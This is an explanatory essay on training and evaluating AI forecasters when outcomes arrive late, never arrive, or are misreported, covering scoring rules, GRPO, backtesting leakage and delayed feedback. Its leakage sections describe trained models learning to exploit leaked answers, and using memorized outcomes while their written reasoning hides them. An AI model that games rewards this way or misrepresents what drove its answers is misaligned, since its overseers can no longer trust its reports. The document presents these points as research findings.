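# Training and scoring AI forecasters when outcomes arrive late or only through reports

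## Events, reports and scores

An AI forecaster is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions about the future with probabilities. Asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, it might return 0.35, normally with some reasoning. Its developers can train it on its own forecasts by waiting until they know what happened, scoring each forecast, and adjusting the model so that forecasts that score well become more likely. Nobody has to write the answers, because events supply them. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) calls this "free supervision".

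Late outcomes and mistaken reports make AI forecasters hard to train and score. Some outcomes take years to become known, and some never do. Developers learn of the rest mostly from newspapers, agencies and databases, which are sometimes wrong.

### One question, four dates

Suppose an analyst asks a forecaster in May, "Will fighting in district D kill 25 or more people in June?" If it does, four dates matter.

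- Forecast, 20 May. The model gives its probability, using whatever it can read by that day.
- Event, 16 June. The 25th person dies. An event is what happens in the world, whether or not anyone records it.
- First report, 24 June. A regional newspaper publishes a death toll of 31. A report is any published statement that the event did or did not happen, so a database entry counts as much as an article.
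- Resolution, 15 July. The resolver, which may be a person, a program or another language model, reads the reports and gives the question its official answer, Yes. Only now does the forecast have a label, the number that the developers score it against: 1 for Yes, 0 for No.

If the fighting had killed only ten people, the answer would have become No only when the month ended on 30 June. There might also have been no first report, since newspapers seldom report that fewer than 25 people died somewhere. The resolver would then infer No from the lack of reports, even though a massacre in a district without reporters could also go unreported.

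These dates are easy to confuse. Turtel and colleagues date each resolution by the earliest source that supports the outcome, which in district D would be the newspaper story of 24 June. Under that rule, a forecast made on 20 June still counts as a prediction, although the 25th person had died four days earlier. This is reasonable for a model that can only read published text, as long as nothing published by 20 June reveals the answer. But the rule only requires the forecast to come before the report, so the event itself may happen before or after the forecast.

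### Late, missing and wrong labels

A label is late when it is correct but arrives after the developers needed it. They have to wait eight weeks for the label on the district D question. Nobody training a model in 2026 can use the label on a question about whether a peace agreement there will hold until 2035.

A label is missing when a question is never resolved. Journalists may not have reached the district, the database may have stopped covering the country, or the question's writers may have withdrawn it because it was badly worded.

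A label is wrong when the resolution disagrees with the event. For example, a newspaper may have reported 19 deaths when there were 31, or the resolver may have misread an accurate article.

Developers can unintentionally turn one of these faults into another. If they treat every unresolved question as a No, missing labels become wrong ones wherever the event did happen. Dropping unresolved questions leaves cleaner labels but changes the sample. Turtel and colleagues drop them. Their resolver, a language model with access to later news, discards any question it cannot settle with high confidence. Such a filter is likely to remove questions about places like District D, which has one regional newspaper.

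They also argue that the resolver's remaining mistakes add noise but give the forecaster nothing to exploit, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. This separation does stop a model from persuading its resolver. But if the mistakes lean one way, as when some deaths go uncounted and few are invented, they still do harm because they also change which forecast earns the best score.

Labels can also change after they are assigned. ForecastBench (2025), a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people, includes questions about databases such as ACLED, which records armed conflict. ForecastBench resolves these questions as the databases' maintainers update and revise their data. A count of 19 in July can be revised to 31 by September, which can change a question's answer from No to Yes.

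### Scores that make honesty pay

Once a forecast has a label, a formula turns the two numbers into a score. A natural-looking formula can reward exaggeration, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates with a weather forecaster. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and her employer pays her the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports these beliefs, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average. If she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.7 on average.

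A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a probability. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes scoring as a game in which a player quotes a probability, learns the outcome, and receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if the player minimizes the expected penalty by quoting honestly, and strictly proper if every other quote has a larger expected penalty. A rule that never gives a penalty is proper but not strictly proper, since every quote does equally well.

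Two strictly proper rules come up often, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces them to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

To see why honesty wins, let a forecaster believe that the event has probability p, and let her say q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

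p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.7, an honest forecast gives an expected score of 0.21. Forecasting 0.9 or 0.5 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.25, and forecasting 1 adds 0.09, for a total of 0.30. The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of q can lower it. Strictly, p is the probability that the label will be 1, which is the probability of the event only where the labels are right.

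The formula also makes modest errors hard to detect, because they worsen the average score only slightly. A forecaster who says 0.8 whenever the true chance is 0.7 scores on average only 0.01 worse per question than one who says 0.7, and she scores better on the seven questions in ten where the event happens. Telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence takes more than 300 independent questions.

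With few questions, a single late label can matter a good deal. On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, the forecasting company Good Judgment compared its Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, with prices on the betting market Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the Superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. Alaska was still too close to call, and the figures assumed that Mary Peltola would win it. If Dan Sullivan held the seat, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Good Judgment handled this properly by publishing both versions, and the order was the same in each. But one unresolved race in 16 was enough to move the Superforecasters' average by a quarter. (The arithmetic also runs backwards. Flipping one outcome changes the average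 by (2q − 1)/16, so the Superforecasters must have had Peltola at about 68% and the market at about 73%.)

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It also makes honesty the best policy, but it prices dishonesty differently. As *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains, the expected cost of misstating a belief grows with the squared distance under the Brier score, and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence under the log score. For a yes-or-no question that divergence is

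p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04. Under the log score, using natural logarithms, reporting 0.5 worsens the expected score by 0.08 and reporting 0.9 worsens it by 0.15, so the log score penalizes overconfidence more. A forecast of 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which would wreck a training run. Turtel and colleagues, who use the log score as their reward, therefore confine forecasts to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which makes the worst possible reward about −6.9.

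Wrong labels do more harm under the log score for the same reason. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event that happened, but the event is labeled 0, the model scores −4.6 instead of −0.01.

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort forecasts into bins (Turtel and colleagues use ten), compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps. On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Turtel and colleagues' model had an error of 0.22 before training and 0.10 after.

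Large groups of people do fairly well by this standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. In that analysis, collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If one district in ten sees 25 deaths in a typical month, a forecaster who says 0.1 for every district is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding where to send an ambulance. The Brier and log scores distinguish her from a forecaster who can tell which districts are at higher risk. All three measures cover only the questions that someone has resolved.

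### How a model learns from one question

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program computes a reward for it, and the program then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For a forecaster, the reward can be a proper score, with its sign chosen so that higher is better.

A raw reward is hard to interpret, however, because the same Brier score, say 0.16, is poor on an easy question and good on a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the rewards. Suppose a model independently forecasts the fighting in district D four times, giving probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are the negative Brier scores, −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, and their mean is −0.30. Subtracting the mean from each reward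 gives the "advantage", which determines the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage if the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 |

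Training makes the answers 0.6 and 0.8 more likely and the other two less likely. Turtel and colleagues use this scheme with four forecasts per question and the log score instead of the Brier score. They apply the advantage to every word fragment the model wrote before the number, so the reasoning that led to 0.8 becomes more likely along with the answer itself.

A single question can reward the wrong forecast. Here the event happened, so the highest forecast gained the most, and a forecast of 1 would have gained even more. Other questions correct this. Over many cases like district D in which the true chance is 0.7, three in ten will have the opposite outcome, and the last column of the table gives the average push. The forecasts 0.6 and 0.8 get the same average push because they are equally far from 0.7. A proper score favors the true probability only on average, so GRPO needs many labels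 before this correction becomes reliable.

The table also shows the effect of a wrong label. If 31 people died and the resolver answered No, the fourth column applies. Training then strengthens the reasoning that produced 0.2 and weakens the reasoning that produced 0.8, by the same amounts as if No were correct.

### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs tournaments that pit AI forecasters, or bots, against its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is not a significant gap (p = 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.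 Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were within the margin of error of the superforecasters' median forecast, but the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. All these results come from questions with usable labels. For the spring 2026 tournament, whose questions resolved between January and May, Metaculus compared the two teams on 99 questions, excluding any that were annulled or had other resolution problems.

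## Training on past events whose outcomes are already known

A developer who doesn't want to wait for a label can ask about something that has already happened. In December 2026 she can take the question about district D, give a model only what people could read on 20 May, collect its forecast and score it immediately, because the answer came out in July. Researchers call this backtesting. It works only if neither the model's training data nor anything it can look up includes information about what happened after 20 May.

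### The 2025 Polymarket study

The current approach goes back to *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date between each question's opening and scheduled close, and fetched news headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter model read the headlines and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward. The researchers later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

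On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score was 0.215 before training. After training, with seven forecasts combined for each question, it was 0.190. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market. The researchers simulated betting one share on every question, and the trained model made $52 on $433 of bets. But every model made money, even the untrained one, so the simulation may have been too easy.

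The study's most useful finding is that one step in standard GRPO is a mistake for forecasting. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9, and the model gives two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores slightly better (0 against −0.01), for an advantage of +0.005 before the division. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 1 scores −1 against −0.81, for an advantage of −0.095. If nine of ten such events happen, the forecast of 1 gains 0.045 and loses 0.095, so training correctly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage in a pair into +1 or −1, regardless of the size of the difference in reward. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 nine times and −1 once, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

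That is roughly what happened. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. On a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the standard model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000.

Training on outcomes doesn't always work, even with leak-free evidence. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models resolved questions and access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in yes-or-no outcomes, and tested the explanation with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the correct answers, and another on coin flips weighted by those answers, so that a problem with the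 answer 70 had a 70% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. After 512 problems, the first model scored about 0.75 for correctness and the second about 0.65, slightly worse than the 0.675 of a model that learned only the answer format. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation and thinks it weakened the results. But the division doesn't easily explain the 50% answers, since it normally pushes forecasts toward the extremes. The small number of examples seems a likelier cause of the poor results, at least for the arithmetic.

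### Future-as-Label, step by step

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues drop the division and automate the rest of the process:

1. They freeze an archive of news articles at a cutoff date. A program uses only that archive to write a yes-or-no question about the following days or weeks.
2. The model, Qwen3-32B, reads articles dated no later than the cutoff and forecasts four times.
3. The resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and answers the question. Its weights never change.
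4. Each forecast earns its log score as a reward, and GRPO updates the model.

The researchers prepared every question and answer before training began, so training did not have to wait for outcomes. Questions written from news have their own biases, and models that resolve questions make mistakes. The 5,120 training questions have cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025. The reported results come from the model after one pass through these questions, which took 160 updates of 32 questions each. Both test sets start in February 2025. One has 500 questions produced in the same way as the training questions, and the other has 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus.

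| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated questions: Brier | Generated questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat a model seven times its size on every measure, but it started from a low base. Before training, its log score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than if it had answered 50% to every question. Doing that gives a log score of −0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25.

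Much of the improvement probably came from correcting systematic errors in the model's probabilities, not from a better understanding of events. If the forecasts in a bin are too high by g on average, lowering them all by g improves the bin's Brier score by g². An average gap of 0.218 across bins therefore accounts for at least 0.218² ≈ 0.047 of the Brier score, and training improved that score by 0.068. So a simple correction to the untrained model's forecasts might have achieved about two-thirds of the gain. This estimate is rough because, with 293 questions, some of the measured gap is chance. The correction would still be useful to anyone relying on the forecasts, but it is little evidence that the model got better at telling which events were likely.

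### Adding research

A model can't forecast well from a few headlines, so Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, had search agents research every question before training and stored their summaries as fixed prompts. Its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, describes how it then trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model described when the event might next happen as a weighted mix of scenarios, and a program used that mix to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

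Mantic tested the model on a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using a log score rescaled so that forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

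The summaries and scenario tools mattered more than the training. Without them, the model gained 3 points instead of 7 and never caught up with an untrained model that had them. The trained model was also useful in combination with other models because its errors differed from theirs. The best mix of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

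Mantic used the Brier score as the reward, although the test used a log score. Training was more stable with the Brier score, and Mantic suggests that its limited range may be why. The log score penalizes confident misses so much more heavily that a few surprises or wrong labels can dominate an update. *Future-as-Label* shows that the log score can also work, at least when extreme forecasts are limited as they were in that paper.

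Training on fixed summaries can't improve a model's search for evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made the search part of training in *Do Your Own Research*. For each question, their model, a version of Qwen3.5, gets up to ten steps in which it can run three web searches, open pages and retrieve financial data before submitting a probability. GRPO then reinforces or weakens the whole sequence, including the searches. They trained the model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 that resolved after all the training questions. They hid Polymarket's prices because every model they tried shifted its forecasts toward the price when it could see it.

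After training, the model tried 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8, and it submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Afifi and colleagues also report that it finished ahead of every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The market's prices scored 0.189 on the same questions, so more accurate forecasts were possible.

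The leak filter may be partly to blame. It blocks prediction-market sites, removes results and lines with dates after the cutoff, and has another language model, Claude Haiku, judge whatever remains. In one published run, the trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open. The model's estimate had dropped to 8% before it found an April article about ongoing negotiations and raised the estimate to 75%. But the talks seemed to be going through mediators, so it submitted 20%, and the question resolved No. That was a good forecast, but an analyst working on 11 June could have read far more about those talks than the filter let through.

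### How the future gets into a backtest

Leakage in a test inflates a model's score, and leakage in training data can also make the model worse at forecasting. Forecasts based on the leaked answer earn the highest rewards, so the model learns to look for giveaways that real questions about the future don't contain. Developers still tend to guard their tests more carefully than their training data. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 remove test questions whose headlines contained later information, but they list this among the extra precautions for the test set only.

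Most backtests that use search rely on a search engine's date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. Another explained how the Electoral College works, which a search engine in 2019 would have had little reason to connect with that day. The connection comes from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The old article doesn't mention the attack, but a forecaster could infer from its high ranking that something about US elections will happen on that date. Similarly, results for "wuhan" from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

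Edited pages are a cruder and very common problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked roughly 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of questions, and at least one that revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

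For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, the date filter returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. The date printed on a page can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. If a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, a reader can infer that there was none by 2024.

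El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts on 93 questions. With no search results, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244. The score fell to 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks, but only to 0.242 with clean pages, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of search in this experiment came from leaked information. The same model judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

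A model can also have learned the answer in training. Developers publish training cutoffs mainly to warn users about stale information, and some later data may get into the training set. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, 15 November. It might have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

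In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues write that all their training events resolved after the knowledge cutoff of their model, Qwen3-32B. Those questions start in July 2024, but in *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) put the cutoff of a sibling model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about March 2025. If Qwen3-32B has a similar cutoff, its pretraining data could cover most of the training events and some of the test events. Its score of 0.247 before training was close to chance, which suggests that it did not readily recall the outcomes. Training could still have taught it to use weakly memorized outcomes that it had not been drawing on before.

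Finally, training questions can reveal each other's answers. A model that has learned from one question who won an election can infer who won the primaries before it. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues went through the questions only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model "learns the future". They also dated every test forecast after the last training outcome. Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, but its test comes from the second quarter of that year, so some training outcomes postdate the test. Mantic mentions no safeguard against this in its post.

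Training on questions in chronological order gives a model little practice at forecasting a year ahead, as Paleka and colleagues point out. By the time the model reaches a question about June, it has already learned from the outcomes in May, so it mostly practices forecasting the next few weeks.

### Measuring the leak

Auditors often compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorized an outcome, and compared the earlier of these questions with the later ones. Four of the five still failed the check, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score.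 A model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, so it can do better on earlier questions without having seen the answers.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on events from before its training cutoff. Without any memory of the outcomes, it might still score 0.15, or it might score 0.25, with memory accounting for the difference. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish these cases, so asking more questions doesn't help, and an auditor needs some outside reference.

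One reference is the cutoff, if its date is reliable. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually on either side of it, whereas memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff points to leakage. The other reference is a clean model, meaning one that can't have seen any of the answers, whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score rises from 0.14 on earlier questions to 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model's rises from 0.19 to 0.21. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two increases, 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the suspect model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of clean model. Replacing a well-matched one with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo produced an apparent leak of 0.055 where there had been no significant one.

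Small leaks do surprising damage. Suppose a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the truth. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)², and the model gains

b × w(2 − w),

where b is its honest Brier score on that question. With w = 0.5 the gain is 75% of what full knowledge of the answer would bring. For example, an honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that happens scores 0.49. A leak that moves it halfway to the truth makes it 0.65, which scores 0.12. The formula also implies that leaks matter most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

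The researchers tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's articles included the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such article improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The jump method found the leak at the right date but overestimated its effect as 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the copy trained on them also learned to lean toward No, which made its forecasts worse on questions after the cutoff. A jump is therefore better evidence that a leak exists than of how much to correct for it.

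When Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other developers, they found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. They did find a significant jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. The negative results are only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the comparison could not reliably detect leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. Training improved the Brier score by 0.025 in the Polymarket study and by 0.068 in *Future-as-Label*, so a leak too small for this audit to detect could be as large as the gains developers want to measure.

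### What helps

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between questions whose answers the models had probably seen and questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Some of the remaining gap may reflect easier questions or legitimate knowledge, as Zhang and Stadie explain. But on the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the later cutoff, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

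Checking a model's stated reasoning catches leakage that date-filtered search misses. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break the reasoning into separate claims, look up when each became public, and base the final forecast only on claims that were public before the cutoff. They measure leakage as the share of the reasoning that comes from later information, weighted by how much each claim moved the forecast. Compared with date-filtered search alone, checking claims cut this share by 83–89% on three models and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015. *TEMPO* instead trains the model to avoid citing later information. It rewards accuracy only when no answer in a GRPO group cites a fact from after the cutoff; otherwise, it rewards the group only for citing fewer such facts. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

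Both remedies deal with the model's written reasoning, but a model can use a memory without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning had slightly cleaner written reasoning than other models but a larger gap. Rewarding clean citations could make this worse. Zhang and Stadie report that *TEMPO* also improved performance by 6–13% on some tasks, but they tested it on events the models may have read about in training, so the improvement could come from better reasoning or from memories the models used without mentioning them.

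Web pages saved before the outcome exclude later edits, as do old Wikipedia versions on a smaller scale. A modern search engine still introduces bias when it ranks these pages, so Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or older ranking models, although these find less. The safest way to prevent a model from relying on remembered outcomes is to use only questions that opened after its release. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also considers fresh questions a stronger control than any attempt to infer memorization from scores.

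There have been few live tests of outcome-trained models so far. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* describes one from a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than the baseline on numeric questions (14.6 to 9.3) but lower on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 to 2.4, where 0 is the score for random guessing). The author warns that the sample was small.

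Each new model also reduces the supply of past questions whose outcomes it hasn't learned. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models classified most of the Polymarket questions in its test period as ones whose outcomes they had already learned, and that they were right in about 98% of those cases. Those questions are useless for backtesting these models. A developer who starts with a model released three months ago has three months of clean questions, and none of them can test forecasts more than three months ahead. Backtesting therefore avoids the wait only for outcomes that arrived after the model's release.

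## Live forecasts whose outcomes arrive late or not at all

A developer who has run out of clean past questions can ask her model about future events. Outcomes that don't exist yet can't leak, so live questions avoid the main weakness of backtesting. But she has to keep each forecast until its outcome arrives and decide what to do if an outcome never arrives.

### Storing forecasts until the outcome arrives

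Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe a training system built around a one-day wait. Programs collect candidate events from 72 websites and turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model filters out questions that are unsafe to publish, that don't matter, or that no public source could settle. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and the system picks 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects. Training then follows a daily cycle:

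1. At 20:00 the model receives 500 questions that should resolve the next day. It forecasts each one four times and has to search the web at least once each time.
2. The system stores the whole attempt: the searches, the results they returned, and the final probability.
3. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for the individual source websites look up the outcomes.
4. Where they find one, the system adds the label and the reward to the stored attempt. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model gave no valid probability.
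5. GRPO updates the model on the completed attempts. The update covers the model's search queries but not the text that the search engine returned, since the model didn't write it.

Storing the search results is essential because many of the model's searches would return the answer if it repeated them at 20:30 the next day.

Han and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight days and saved a copy of each every day. They then tested all the copies and the original models on the same 500 new questions on the same day. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved with each day of training, and calibration error gradually fell. Because every copy answered the same questions and could search the same news, the trend can't be due to some copies getting easier questions.

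It is less clear what the models learned. FutureWorld doesn't block access to prediction markets, so a model could improve by learning to find the odds and copy them. A small model that often failed to give a valid probability could also improve just by learning the answer format.

The trained models also beat their untrained versions on a separate daily benchmark with multiple-choice and numeric questions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But a small model that beats GPT-5.4 on one day may have been lucky, because the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day. No more than five are yes-or-no questions, and these make up a quarter of the overall score, so each one is worth at least 5 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 22 to 47 over four days in May 2026.

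Over five days, the programs could not find an outcome for an average of 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time. Some websites had not yet published the result, and organizers had postponed or canceled some events. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, which left about 320 of the 500 each day, or roughly 2,600 over the whole experiment.

Most of the lost labels were probably late rather than permanently missing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that 3.9% of its automatically written questions can never get a valid answer, and gives a historical rate of about 8% for Metaculus. Those questions come from other sources, but both rates are far below 36%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a later attempt might have found some of the outcomes, and for their benchmark they wait two days instead of one.

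Discarding questions wastes labels and can also skew the ones that remain. Suppose the true share of Yes answers is 30%, and the programs find the outcome for 75% of the Yes questions but only 60% of the No questions, perhaps because websites announce things that happen more promptly than things that don't. The programs would find 64.5% of all outcomes, close to FutureWorld's actual rate, and 35% of the labels would be Yes. Han and colleagues give only the overall rate, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

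*When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses late outcomes without retraining a language model. The system forecasts numerical series by combining several statistical forecasters with corrections that a language model proposes. It stores every candidate forecast, used or not. When the outcome arrives, it scores all of them and adjusts how much weight to give each forecaster, which kind of correction to choose, and how far to apply it. It can score every candidate against the same outcome because the forecasts don't affect what happens. If only part of a series has arrived, the system scores that part. Its errors were lower than those of a version with fixed rules in all eight subject areas tested. Adjusting a few weights should require far fewer outcomes than retraining a model, which helps when outcomes arrive slowly.

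### What delay costs a learner

Researchers in online learning study learners that make one prediction after another and improve as feedback arrives. They measure performance by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of predictions, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

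Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that the cost of delay depends on how the outcomes arise. In the worst case, outcomes can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner. A learner can handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learning method, each of which waits for the label on its last forecast before making another. If every label arrives d questions late, it needs d + 1 copies, and each copy sees only n/(d + 1) of the n questions. If the ordinary method has a regret of √n with prompt labels, the total becomes

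(d + 1) × √(n/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)n).

With 10,000 questions and labels that arrive 99 questions late, regret rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, because each copy of the forecaster has to learn everything separately.

Delay increases regret much less when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because it adds loss only on forecasts made while labels are outstanding. Suppose a learner is choosing between two forecasting methods, and one has an average loss 0.05 lower than the other. With 99 labels outstanding, delay adds at most about 99 × 0.05 ≈ 5 to the learner's regret, however long it keeps forecasting. Real events presumably fall between these cases, since the world changes but outcomes aren't chosen to mislead the forecaster.

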